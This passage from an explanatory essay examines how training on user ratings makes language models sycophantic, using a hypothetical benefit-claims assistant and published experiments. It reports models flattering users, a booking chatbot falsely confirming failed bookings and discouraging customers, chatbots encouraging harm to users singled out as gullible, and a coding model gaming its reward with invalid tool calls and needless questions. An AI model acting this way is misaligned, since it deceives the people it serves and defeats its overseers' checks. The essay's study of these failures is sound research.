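| β = 10 | 58% | 1% | 29% | 0.806 |

The average reward rises while the rulings get worse. How much worse they get depends on the share of applicants who are eligible. If four in five were eligible, the overall error rate would fall to about 8% at β = 4, because the wrongful denials the assistant corrected would outnumber the wrongful approvals it added. By β = 10 the error rate would rise again to about 12%. Training on applicants' ratings could therefore help an office that rarely needs to refuse anyone, if the developer stopped early enough.

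### The shift as a covariance

Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the size of the shift for any behaviour. Let g equal 1 when an answer is a wrongful approval and 0 when it is not, so that the average of g is the rate of wrongful approvals. The formula for the trained policy makes the new average equal to the base policy's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z, and Z is the base policy's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the old average of g leaves

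change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So wrongful approvals become more common exactly when the base policy's wrongful approvals tend to have larger factors than its denials. This happens whenever errors are overrepresented among the answers people like, even if nobody rewards error itself.

With only two possible rulings, the formula becomes

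change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base policy's chance of approving, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors for approvals and denials. At β = 4 this gives 0.10 × 0.90 × (31.2 − 11.5) / 13.4, or 13 percentage points, which is the rise from 10% to 23%.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change is roughly β × p × (1 − p) × the difference between the average rewards for approvals and denials. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap. Under light training, its sign alone determines whether wrongful approvals become more or less common.

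The term p × (1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1, so training hardly changes a model that is already certain of its answer. If the base policy approved only one ineligible claim in a thousand, β = 4 would raise that to about 0.3% and β = 10 to 1.2%. If it had a 50% chance of approving a claim, β = 4 would raise that to 73% and β = 10 to 92%.

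Certainty slows the shift but doesn't prevent it. Training multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor regardless of where they start, and at β = 30 even the one-in-a-thousand chance of error would rise to 64%. At moderate pressure, though, most of the damage would be in borderline claims. An auditor who checked only applicants far above the savings limit could find almost nothing wrong even as the assistant became much more lenient about whether an illness prevents someone from working.

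### When averages mislead

Under strong pressure, the mean gap can mispredict whether wrongful approvals become more or less common, because the exponential factor favours the very highest scores. Suppose one denial in ten explains the decision so well that it scores 1.00, while the rest score about 0.57. The average denial then scores 0.61, still below the 0.86 for an approval. Wrongful approvals would rise to about 20% at β = 4 but fall to 6% at β = 20, because the best denials would have displaced almost everything else. If all denials scored 0.61, wrongful approvals would reach 94% at β = 20.

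It therefore matters a lot whether a well-written denial can ever score above an approval. In the British survey, 18% of refused claimants were very satisfied, which is somewhat encouraging, but we can't tell from the survey how they would have rated an approval.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule but uses an answer's rank instead of its score. If every approval scores even slightly above every denial, the procedure picks an approval whenever at least one of the N drafts is an approval. If each draft has a 10% chance of being one, this happens 34% of the time for N = 4 and 81% for N = 16. Shrinking the score gap from 0.25 to 0.01 would not change these percentages.

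The reward gap comes from people's choices between agreeing and correcting answers, because comparing two approvals doesn't show whether approvals should outrank denials. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the win rate into the lead that would produce it. They then average these leads to measure raters' bias. If the formula fits people's choices, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when this bias is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the result still holds when the bias is large enough compared with the error.

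Approvals can win most comparisons with denials and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine in ten approvals beat a denial 60% of the time, while the tenth is garbled and wins once in a thousand comparisons. Approvals would win 54% of comparisons overall, but the garbled ones' rate of losses implies a score low enough to pull the approvals' average below that of denials.

Balancing the opinions in the data doesn't help either. Raters may favour the conservative reply when a conservative wrote the prompt and the liberal reply when a liberal did. A reward model trained on both sets of ratings can learn to reward agreement with the user in general. A benefit office also wouldn't have opposing sides to balance.

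### A penalty on agreement

The simplest correction in the worked example is to subtract 0.25 from the reward for a wrongful approval. Both rulings on an ineligible claim then earn 0.61, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and wrongful approvals stay at 10% for any β.

Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 6 gives a general formula for the smallest penalty that stops agreement with a false claim from increasing, which is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the ordinary result of training among all policies that agree with the falsehood no more often than the base policy. The assistant could therefore keep other improvements, such as clearer wording. Because a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average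 across all prompts that contain a false claim.

The penalty applies only to wrongful approvals, so the developer must know which training claims are ineligible. If the developer penalized every approval by 0.25, ratings would no longer push the assistant towards approving eligible applicants either, and 10% of them would still get a wrongful denial. A developer who knows which claims are ineligible could instead reward correct rulings, which would bring the error rate below 10% rather than hold it there. The penalty is more useful where checked labels are available for only some of the training claims, or where users' ratings contain other information worth keeping.

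The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement can be implicit and that training may exploit a detector's mistakes. For instance, a reply that avoids ruling might escape a penalty on approvals.

They did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked a language model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the comments. They then used one of two public reward models to choose among up to 32 comments. The comments became more sycophantic when chosen with UltraRM, whose training data included human preferences, and less sycophantic when chosen with Starling-RM, a smaller model trained only on AI-generated preferences.

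To compute the penalty, Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a reward model's internal activations to estimate how sycophantic an answer is. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's output from the reward reduced sycophancy with both reward models.

This method still depends on knowing which claims are false, because the probe was trained on about 400 labelled examples. For the factual ones, Papadatos and Freedman kept only questions that a related model had answered correctly, because a probe can't find knowledge that the reward model lacks. A probe might detect an approval that ignores a clearly stated £14,000, but it would have much less to go on if the dispute were about how far the applicant can walk.

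### Centring ratings within each outcome

A developer who doesn't know which claims are ineligible could instead remove the outcome effect by subtracting the average rating for approvals from each approval's rating, and the average rating for denials from each denial's. This is the training equivalent of reporting satisfaction separately for approved and refused applicants.

Suppose half of the denials contain a clear explanation and score 0.70, while the other half are curt and score 0.52. After centring, they score +0.09 and −0.09. Clear and curt approvals, which had scored 0.90 and 0.82, now score +0.04 and −0.04. Centring therefore preserves the difference in score between clear and curt answers. At β = 10, the share of denials with a clear explanation would rise from 50% to 86%.

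These comparisons never contained information about which ruling was right. Two denials of the same claim are either both correct or both wrong, so comparing them can show which is better worded but not whether the assistant should have denied the claim. Approvals and denials now both average zero, so light training isn't pushed toward either.

Stronger training can still change the rulings, for reasons unrelated to the benefit rules. In this example, wording affects the ratings of denials more than those of approvals, as research on procedural justice would predict, so the best denials score higher than the best approvals after centring. At β = 10, the assistant would therefore be stricter with eligible and ineligible applicants alike. Wrongful approvals would fall from 10% to about 8%, while wrongful denials would rise from 10% to about 13%.

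Ratings pooled from many applicants may still contain a clue about which denials were wrong. If wrongly denied applicants are the angriest, the reward model may learn to give lower scores to denials of claims like theirs. The ratings would usually contain no such clue about wrongful approvals.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the reward model scores an answer on a list of named behaviours and the developer can prevent it from giving positive weight to undesirable ones. If the list included clarity and courtesy but not whether the assistant approved the claim, the reward model would have less room to learn the outcome effect. The reward model would still need someone else's judgment of the ruling.

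### How often rewards favour agreement

The theory shows what happens if the reward favours agreement, but how often it does has to be measured. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken view, such as a wrong answer the user believed, or had the user ask whether the model was sure of its reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

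The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The agreeing answers may also have differed in style, because they came from different instructions. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a more encouraging tone could explain part of the tilt. They also did not control for length, and the padded peer reviews showed that raters can prefer longer text that contains nothing new.

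They next tested whether the tilt predicted how answers would change by applying best-of-N to a different language model, which they did not instruct to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. Some match was expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to choose the answers, but the test shows that the tilt carried over to another model's answers. In the one pair of models compared, the model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

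Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, provide better evidence on the effect of pressure during training. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, using 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Each value had one scoring guide that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained to emphasize their opposites. The difference was 1.7 points after 500 steps and 3 points after 1,000.

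The AI judge's instructions caused the problem, even though the judge had no stake in the answers. One instruction was to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". An agency that replaced applicants' ratings with an AI judge of supportiveness could therefore bring back the same pressure. Other values, which the researchers picked at random, moved the models in both directions.

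### Mixed results in real training

Sharma and colleagues had already found signs of both effects in 2023. They analysed 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had collected and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

They then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such authorship mistakes and to give feedback that echoed the user's tastes.

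The theory allows a reward to favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, so mixed results don't refute it. The rate of repeating mistakes moved in opposite directions under the two procedures, which is harder to explain because both used the same reward model. The procedures started from different models, and reinforcement learning used its own mix of prompts. Shapira and colleagues also assume that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so learning from praise for a poem may affect how it handles a factual mistake.

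Wording made a large difference in another test by Sharma and colleagues, who wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and had the Claude 2 reward model score them. A persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception beat a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually lost to a correction that explained the mistake, but still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Similarly, a curt denial could lose to a persuasive wrongful approval in cases where a well-explained denial would not.

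Human raters also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters were crowd-workers who had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors show the effect of limited knowledge rather than of a stake in the answer.

More recent work disputes how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 17 models in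 which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues' results fit the theory better than their title suggests. Theorem 1 describes a change from the base policy, and Shapira and colleagues write that optimization can amplify a bias but doesn't create it. If the reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, the average may barely change. A stable average is little reassurance for a benefit office, because many of the prompts it handles call for an unwelcome answer. Yang and colleagues also studied general-purpose preference data, which can't show what would happen if refused applicants supplied the ratings.

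### When the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder, even if she knows that the user is wrong. Or she may share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches her own belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater and the user then have the same beliefs. They therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from independent people.

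This would answer the question Schulman inspired about whether prompt writers should label answers. But the conjecture is about beliefs, and applicants also have money at stake, so their ratings could be biased even if the conjecture is false.

The closest thing to a test is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public enter prompts and vote on the answers. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, crowd-workers play the user. In Community Alignment, paid annotators in five countries made the choices. An AI grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. Its last row instead counts answers that agreed when they should have challenged the user.

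| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

The third row seems to support the conjecture, since real users rewarded agreement with their invalid moral claims far more than the other groups did. The effect of higher stakes also fits the conjecture. As the user's claim became more consequential, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowd-workers in HH-RLHF. People may find it easier to prefer an unwelcome answer when the problem isn't their own.

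The other rows give less support. Chatbot Arena's figures are slightly lower than HH-RLHF's, both across all claims and for inappropriate agreement. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreeing was right. The collections differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, so they did not test the part of the conjecture about policies.

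Community Alignment could support a closer comparison. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the collection, annotators first ranked answers to preset prompts, then wrote their own prompts and ranked those answers. A researcher could check whether the same people favoured agreement more on their own prompts. But the comparison could be skewed because people may write more opinionated prompts than a researcher would, and because everyone ranked the preset prompts first. A cleaner experiment would pair strangers and have both rate the same answers to both of their prompts, so that ratings of one's own prompts and ratings of a stranger's covered identical material. Some prompts would have to request something the rater actually wanted, to test the effect of a stake as well as a belief.

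## ChatGPT's 2025 update trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the people who wrote the prompts. It began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about what went wrong.

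Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI wrote in a second, longer post that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

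Late on Sunday 27 April, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Adding thumbs to the reward

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. OpenAI believes that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

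The claims assistant shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward based on checked rulings scores a correct denial 0.20 above a wrongful approval, while applicants' thumbs ratings score the approval 0.25 above the denial. If thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the denial still leads by about 0.09. The developer then adds a second sign of approval, such as whether applicants use the assistant again, which favours approvals just as strongly and also gets a quarter of the weight. Checked rulings now make up only half of the reward, and the wrongful approval leads by 0.025. By the covariance result, light training would then make wrongful approvals more common, even though the denial would still lead if the developer had added only one of the two signals.

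OpenAI's update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Why the tests passed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Yet, as Fortune pointed out, OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test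 in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and the A/B test included the few that did best on intelligence and safety tests. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

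This test had the same bias as the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and it then scores higher on a test based on further ratings. Using different people for the test doesn't help if they like flattery too.

In the earlier worked example, light training on applicants' ratings raised the average reward from 0.735 to 0.759, but the share of wrong rulings also rose from 10% to 14%. If those rewards are the shares of applicants who press thumbs-up, a test of each version on 10,000 applicants would favor the worse version by 2.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests, and a bigger test would make the agency more confident in the wrong choice.

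Such a test can also do harm when the model isn't trained on ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that developers who choose releases by A/B testing implicitly optimize their models to keep users coming back. Releasing the version that users like most is similar to best-of-N, except that it selects among whole models instead of single answers.

The expert testers were the closest OpenAI had to independent raters, and some of them thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team may not have reported the problem formally, but the employees' account suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than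 its post implies.

OpenAI released the update because test users had liked it, and later said releasing it was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results look good.

Public complaints exposed the problem within days, partly because people can recognize flattery. A benefit agency couldn't rely on complaints to expose wrongful approvals, so it would need to test every new version of its model on its own set of claims with known answers, including plenty of ineligible ones.

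### How much of the flattery came from the thumbs

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's staff examined how they had made HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's posts describes testing this by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models.

The new thumbs signal is unlikely to explain all of the sycophancy, because the late-March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this problem.

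Other kinds of user approval may have contributed to the earlier version. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on user signals did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept using the signals in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

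Sycophancy can also come from the example answers that a model imitates before it learns from any ratings, as Yang and colleagues found in open models. They argue that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from what developers choose to train on. That is also a fair point about GPT-4o, since OpenAI decided how much users' ratings should count.

OpenAI's posts discuss flattery and emotional validation but give no figures on whether the updated model made more factual errors or complied with more requests it should have refused. There is no rule like a savings limit for judging a business idea, so some of the excessive praise was not clearly false. The incident makes it more plausible that applicants' ratings would corrupt a claims assistant, but it doesn't show how quickly or how badly.

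The HH update is also a poor guide to the total harm from sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was in general use for only a few days, and some of these conversations began before its release.

### Which Claude conversations users liked

Anthropic has published more systematic evidence on what users reward. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a newer Claude model to identify conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI.

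All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. In a separate sample of unrated chats, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were plotting against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

The share of thumbs-up was well below average in conversations with signs that users had actually acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. It was still above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can adopt false beliefs without noticing. The low ratings are less surprising, because the classifier used expressions of regret to identify harmful actions.

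A wrongly approved applicant is like the user with a false belief, so asking her for a rating later would help only if she had discovered the mistake by then.

The comparison can't show that Claude's validation caused the higher ratings. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who come for reassurance may be generous raters, though the pattern held across all the subjects the researchers examined.

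The classifier may also have made mistakes. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations, so a reader of Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, suspected that false alarms could outnumber real cases. Random false alarms would bring the flagged conversations' ratings closer to average, hiding part of a real difference. But if the classifier tended to mistake warm, grateful conversations for harmful ones, it would exaggerate the difference.

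Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models rated replies as these users did. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a harmful answer, for example by including a claim the user wanted confirmed, and used the model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The share of harmful replies picked changed little as the number to choose from increased. Rewarding more than user approval may therefore avoid encouraging this behaviour, but it doesn't necessarily discourage it. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that judged the replies was inconsistent.

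### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is closer to the problem of unfavourable rulings because it involved refusals. Users put a heart on only about one message in a thousand. Every other message counted as a zero, so a reply that infuriated a user got the same label as one that left her indifferent. Han and colleagues found that the resulting reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. They tried to filter out the examples that caused this with a small safety classifier, but it barely helped.

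The researchers left the bias in the heart reward and relied on a separate safety reward, trained on experts' labels, to counteract it. A third reward scored helpfulness. They then compared three models that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, and gave each at least a million prompts from live users.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
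| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Unsafe answers rose by a little over a percentage point and did not rise further when the heart reward tripled. The safety reward probably prevented a larger increase, though a fair test would need a fourth model trained without that reward. The equivalent for a claims assistant would be a separate reward for correct rulings alongside applicants' ratings.

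The "bye" figures show a cruder way to please users. People often put a heart on a friendly goodbye, so the models learned to say goodbye more often. The model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when nobody was leaving.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the heart reward model to help decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, its average score closely tracked changes in the number of hearts from live users (a correlation of 0.95), but the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Relying on it alone to decide releases could repeat OpenAI's mistake, and the researchers recommend using it only together with checks on factuality, safety and other qualities.

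### Code that users keep

Training on users' behaviour is less risky when users want a correct answer and can tell whether they got one. Programmers usually want code that works, and they often find out soon whether it does. Cursor makes use of this in two products. Its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training the model on which suggestions people accept or reject.

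Composer, which carries out larger coding tasks, can get a new version every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that training on live responses made its edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures also come from users, but a programmer keeping code is at least some evidence that it works, whereas an applicant keeping a benefit payment is no evidence that she was entitled to it.

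Composer still found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that the failures would not count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the problem because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward. Without that change, Composer would have made far fewer edits. A claims assistant could similarly avoid thumbs-down ratings by asking for one more document whenever it should deny a claim. An agency could track how often its assistant gives a clear ruling and count needless delays as failures.

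### What OpenAI did next

In its first post after the incident, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, states that the company had changed how it used feedback, without explaining what the change was, and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

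The same post describes people returning to ChatGPT each day, week or month as a sign that it is useful. That measure wouldn't have stopped the April update, because HH had done well at bringing people back each day. People may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. Asking users a month later how its advice had turned out would be a better check, at least when they knew the outcome.

OpenAI released a less validating model, GPT-5, in August 2025, and some users complained that it was cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

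That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. An excerpt from the Journal's report, reposted by Low (2025), says these signals included one-click ratings from users rather than professional evaluations. Relying on such ratings had substantially increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day, and Altman reportedly thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects.

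## Experiments with simulated customers who must be given bad news

Williams and colleagues built a test in which the chatbot always has bad news to give, whereas OpenAI and Meta trained on reactions to products in which honest answers were mostly welcome. The chatbot takes bookings with a tool that always fails, so the truthful reply is that the booking didn't go through. Customers tend to give low marks to replies that mention the error. The customers are simulated, so the researchers could train on their marks repeatedly and see what the chatbot said instead of reporting the error.

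### A booking tool that always fails

The simulated customers want a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or a ticket for an event. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 3,200 opening conversations for each type of booking. In one, a customer asks for an anniversary dinner at a rooftop restaurant. The chatbot asks for the details, the customer supplies them, and the chatbot sends a request to the booking tool. The tool returns an error message and an instruction not to give false information after an error. The customer sees neither the request nor the error.

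A second language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the customer and rated the chatbot's replies from one to ten. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. A round of training typically used 160 conversations per environment, which gave ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. They then adjusted the chatbot using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which can learn from individually rated replies and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. The adjusted chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising. A company that releases a chatbot, collects thumbs ratings, retrains it and releases it again would follow much the same procedure.

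The chatbot also started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Before the experiment, it handled failed bookings with almost no problems, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

This is compatible with the mathematical result that training hardly changes a model that already gives the same answer almost every time, because that result concerns a single round. If each round multiplied the odds of a lie by ten, a chance of one in a thousand would grow to 50% after three rounds and 91% after four. Training can only reinforce a behaviour that the chatbot has produced at least once. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at finding small changes in harmless replies that raise the rating, so the chatbot may have started by playing errors down and only later left them out.

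### Lying, discouraging and carrying on

The chatbot learned three main ways to avoid telling customers about the error. It told some customers that the booking had succeeded. For instance, it sent the couple with the anniversary a cheerful confirmation of a table for two at 7:30 on a Friday evening. It talked other customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Sometimes it carried on as if it had never tried to book, often by asking for more information.

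These behaviors match two of the three ways a claims assistant could raise its score. The false confirmation is like a wrongful approval, while discouraging the customer and asking for more details are both ways to avoid ruling. Cursor's coding model also learned to ask questions when a real attempt might earn a bad mark. The booking chatbot could have used the third way, giving the same bad news more kindly, by apologizing and suggesting that the customer phone the restaurant. Instead, it mentioned the error less and less as training went on.

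The customers' ratings had two separate flaws. Customers marked down the honest reply because they wanted the booking, which is an outcome effect. They rewarded the false confirmation because they couldn't see that the tool had failed, which is the hidden-information problem Lang and colleagues described. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll points out that every customer in this setting can be fooled, at least for the moment, because none of them can check.

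The false confirmation is an imperfect model of a wrongful approval, because a benefit applicant with £14,000 already knows the relevant facts. Her case is worse in one way, because she actually gets the money if she is wrongly approved, while the couple will discover the lie when they reach the restaurant.

The researchers also trained chatbots in three other settings. In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling or drug use and want encouragement to continue. In the advice setting, they ask whether to do something risky for the first time. In the political setting, they ask about contested issues in words that reveal their own views. The chatbots learned to encourage the gambling and drug use, to leave out the risks, and to agree with extreme opinions.

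Chatbots sometimes applied what they learned in one setting to another. The chatbot trained to give risky advice consistently lied about failed bookings, although it had never trained on any. If an agency used ratings to train an assistant on general enquiries, the assistant's rulings on claims might therefore change too.

### Singling out the users who reward bad answers

In most of these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is plausible for the booking setting but much less so for therapy, where many people would appreciate a chatbot telling them a hard truth. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with a mixture of users. Some gave high marks to replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, and the rest to replies that challenged it with compassion. Before each conversation, the chatbot received notes about the user's history and character, which described the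 first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the second as independent.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of a restaurant owner who has shouted at his staff and his wife. Both send the same message, and they differ only in the character traits in the notes. The chatbot offered to help one find the causes of his anger, but told the other that his staff were incompetent and his wife should be more submissive.

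The model did almost the same amount of harm to the users who rewarded it whether they were a large or a small share of the total. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* suggests that the absolute number of such users may matter more than their share, just as a language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about the city. If this is right, a popular chatbot could learn to mistreat a very small minority, because 2% of a million ratings is still 20,000.

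The word "gullible" might have made it too obvious which users would reward harm, so the researchers tried other clues, this time with equal numbers of both kinds of user. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that users who rewarded harm owned red things and the others owned blue things. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster from the colours than from the descriptions of character, possibly because a model with safety training takes extra care with users described as gullible.

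The chatbot found it harder to single out the users who rewarded harm when users' opening messages were identical or nearly identical, and it had to judge them by their responses. In that case, it had harmful conversations with 75% of the users who rewarded harm and 20% of those who didn't.

A benefit office has a different mixture, because nearly all ineligible applicants would prefer an approval. But only some will accept a well-explained denial, and the application may contain clues about who will. An assistant could learn to be lenient with people who write angrily, or with people from a town where refused applicants happen to give harsher ratings. The colour experiment suggests that the clue can be unrelated to the claim. An agency could check for this leniency by submitting the same ineligible claim many times, varying the tone, name and address, and comparing the rulings.

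Hired raters offer some protection here. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When users rate the answers themselves, their messages and history give the model information about the person who will rate it.

After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether developers could train a model to recognize users who reward harm and leave out their ratings. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the chatbot itself seemed to distinguish the traits that mattered. It could work for a therapy chatbot if such users are few. In a benefit office, developers would have to discard the ratings of most people who were refused, including those the assistant had wrongly refused.

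### Mixing in safety data

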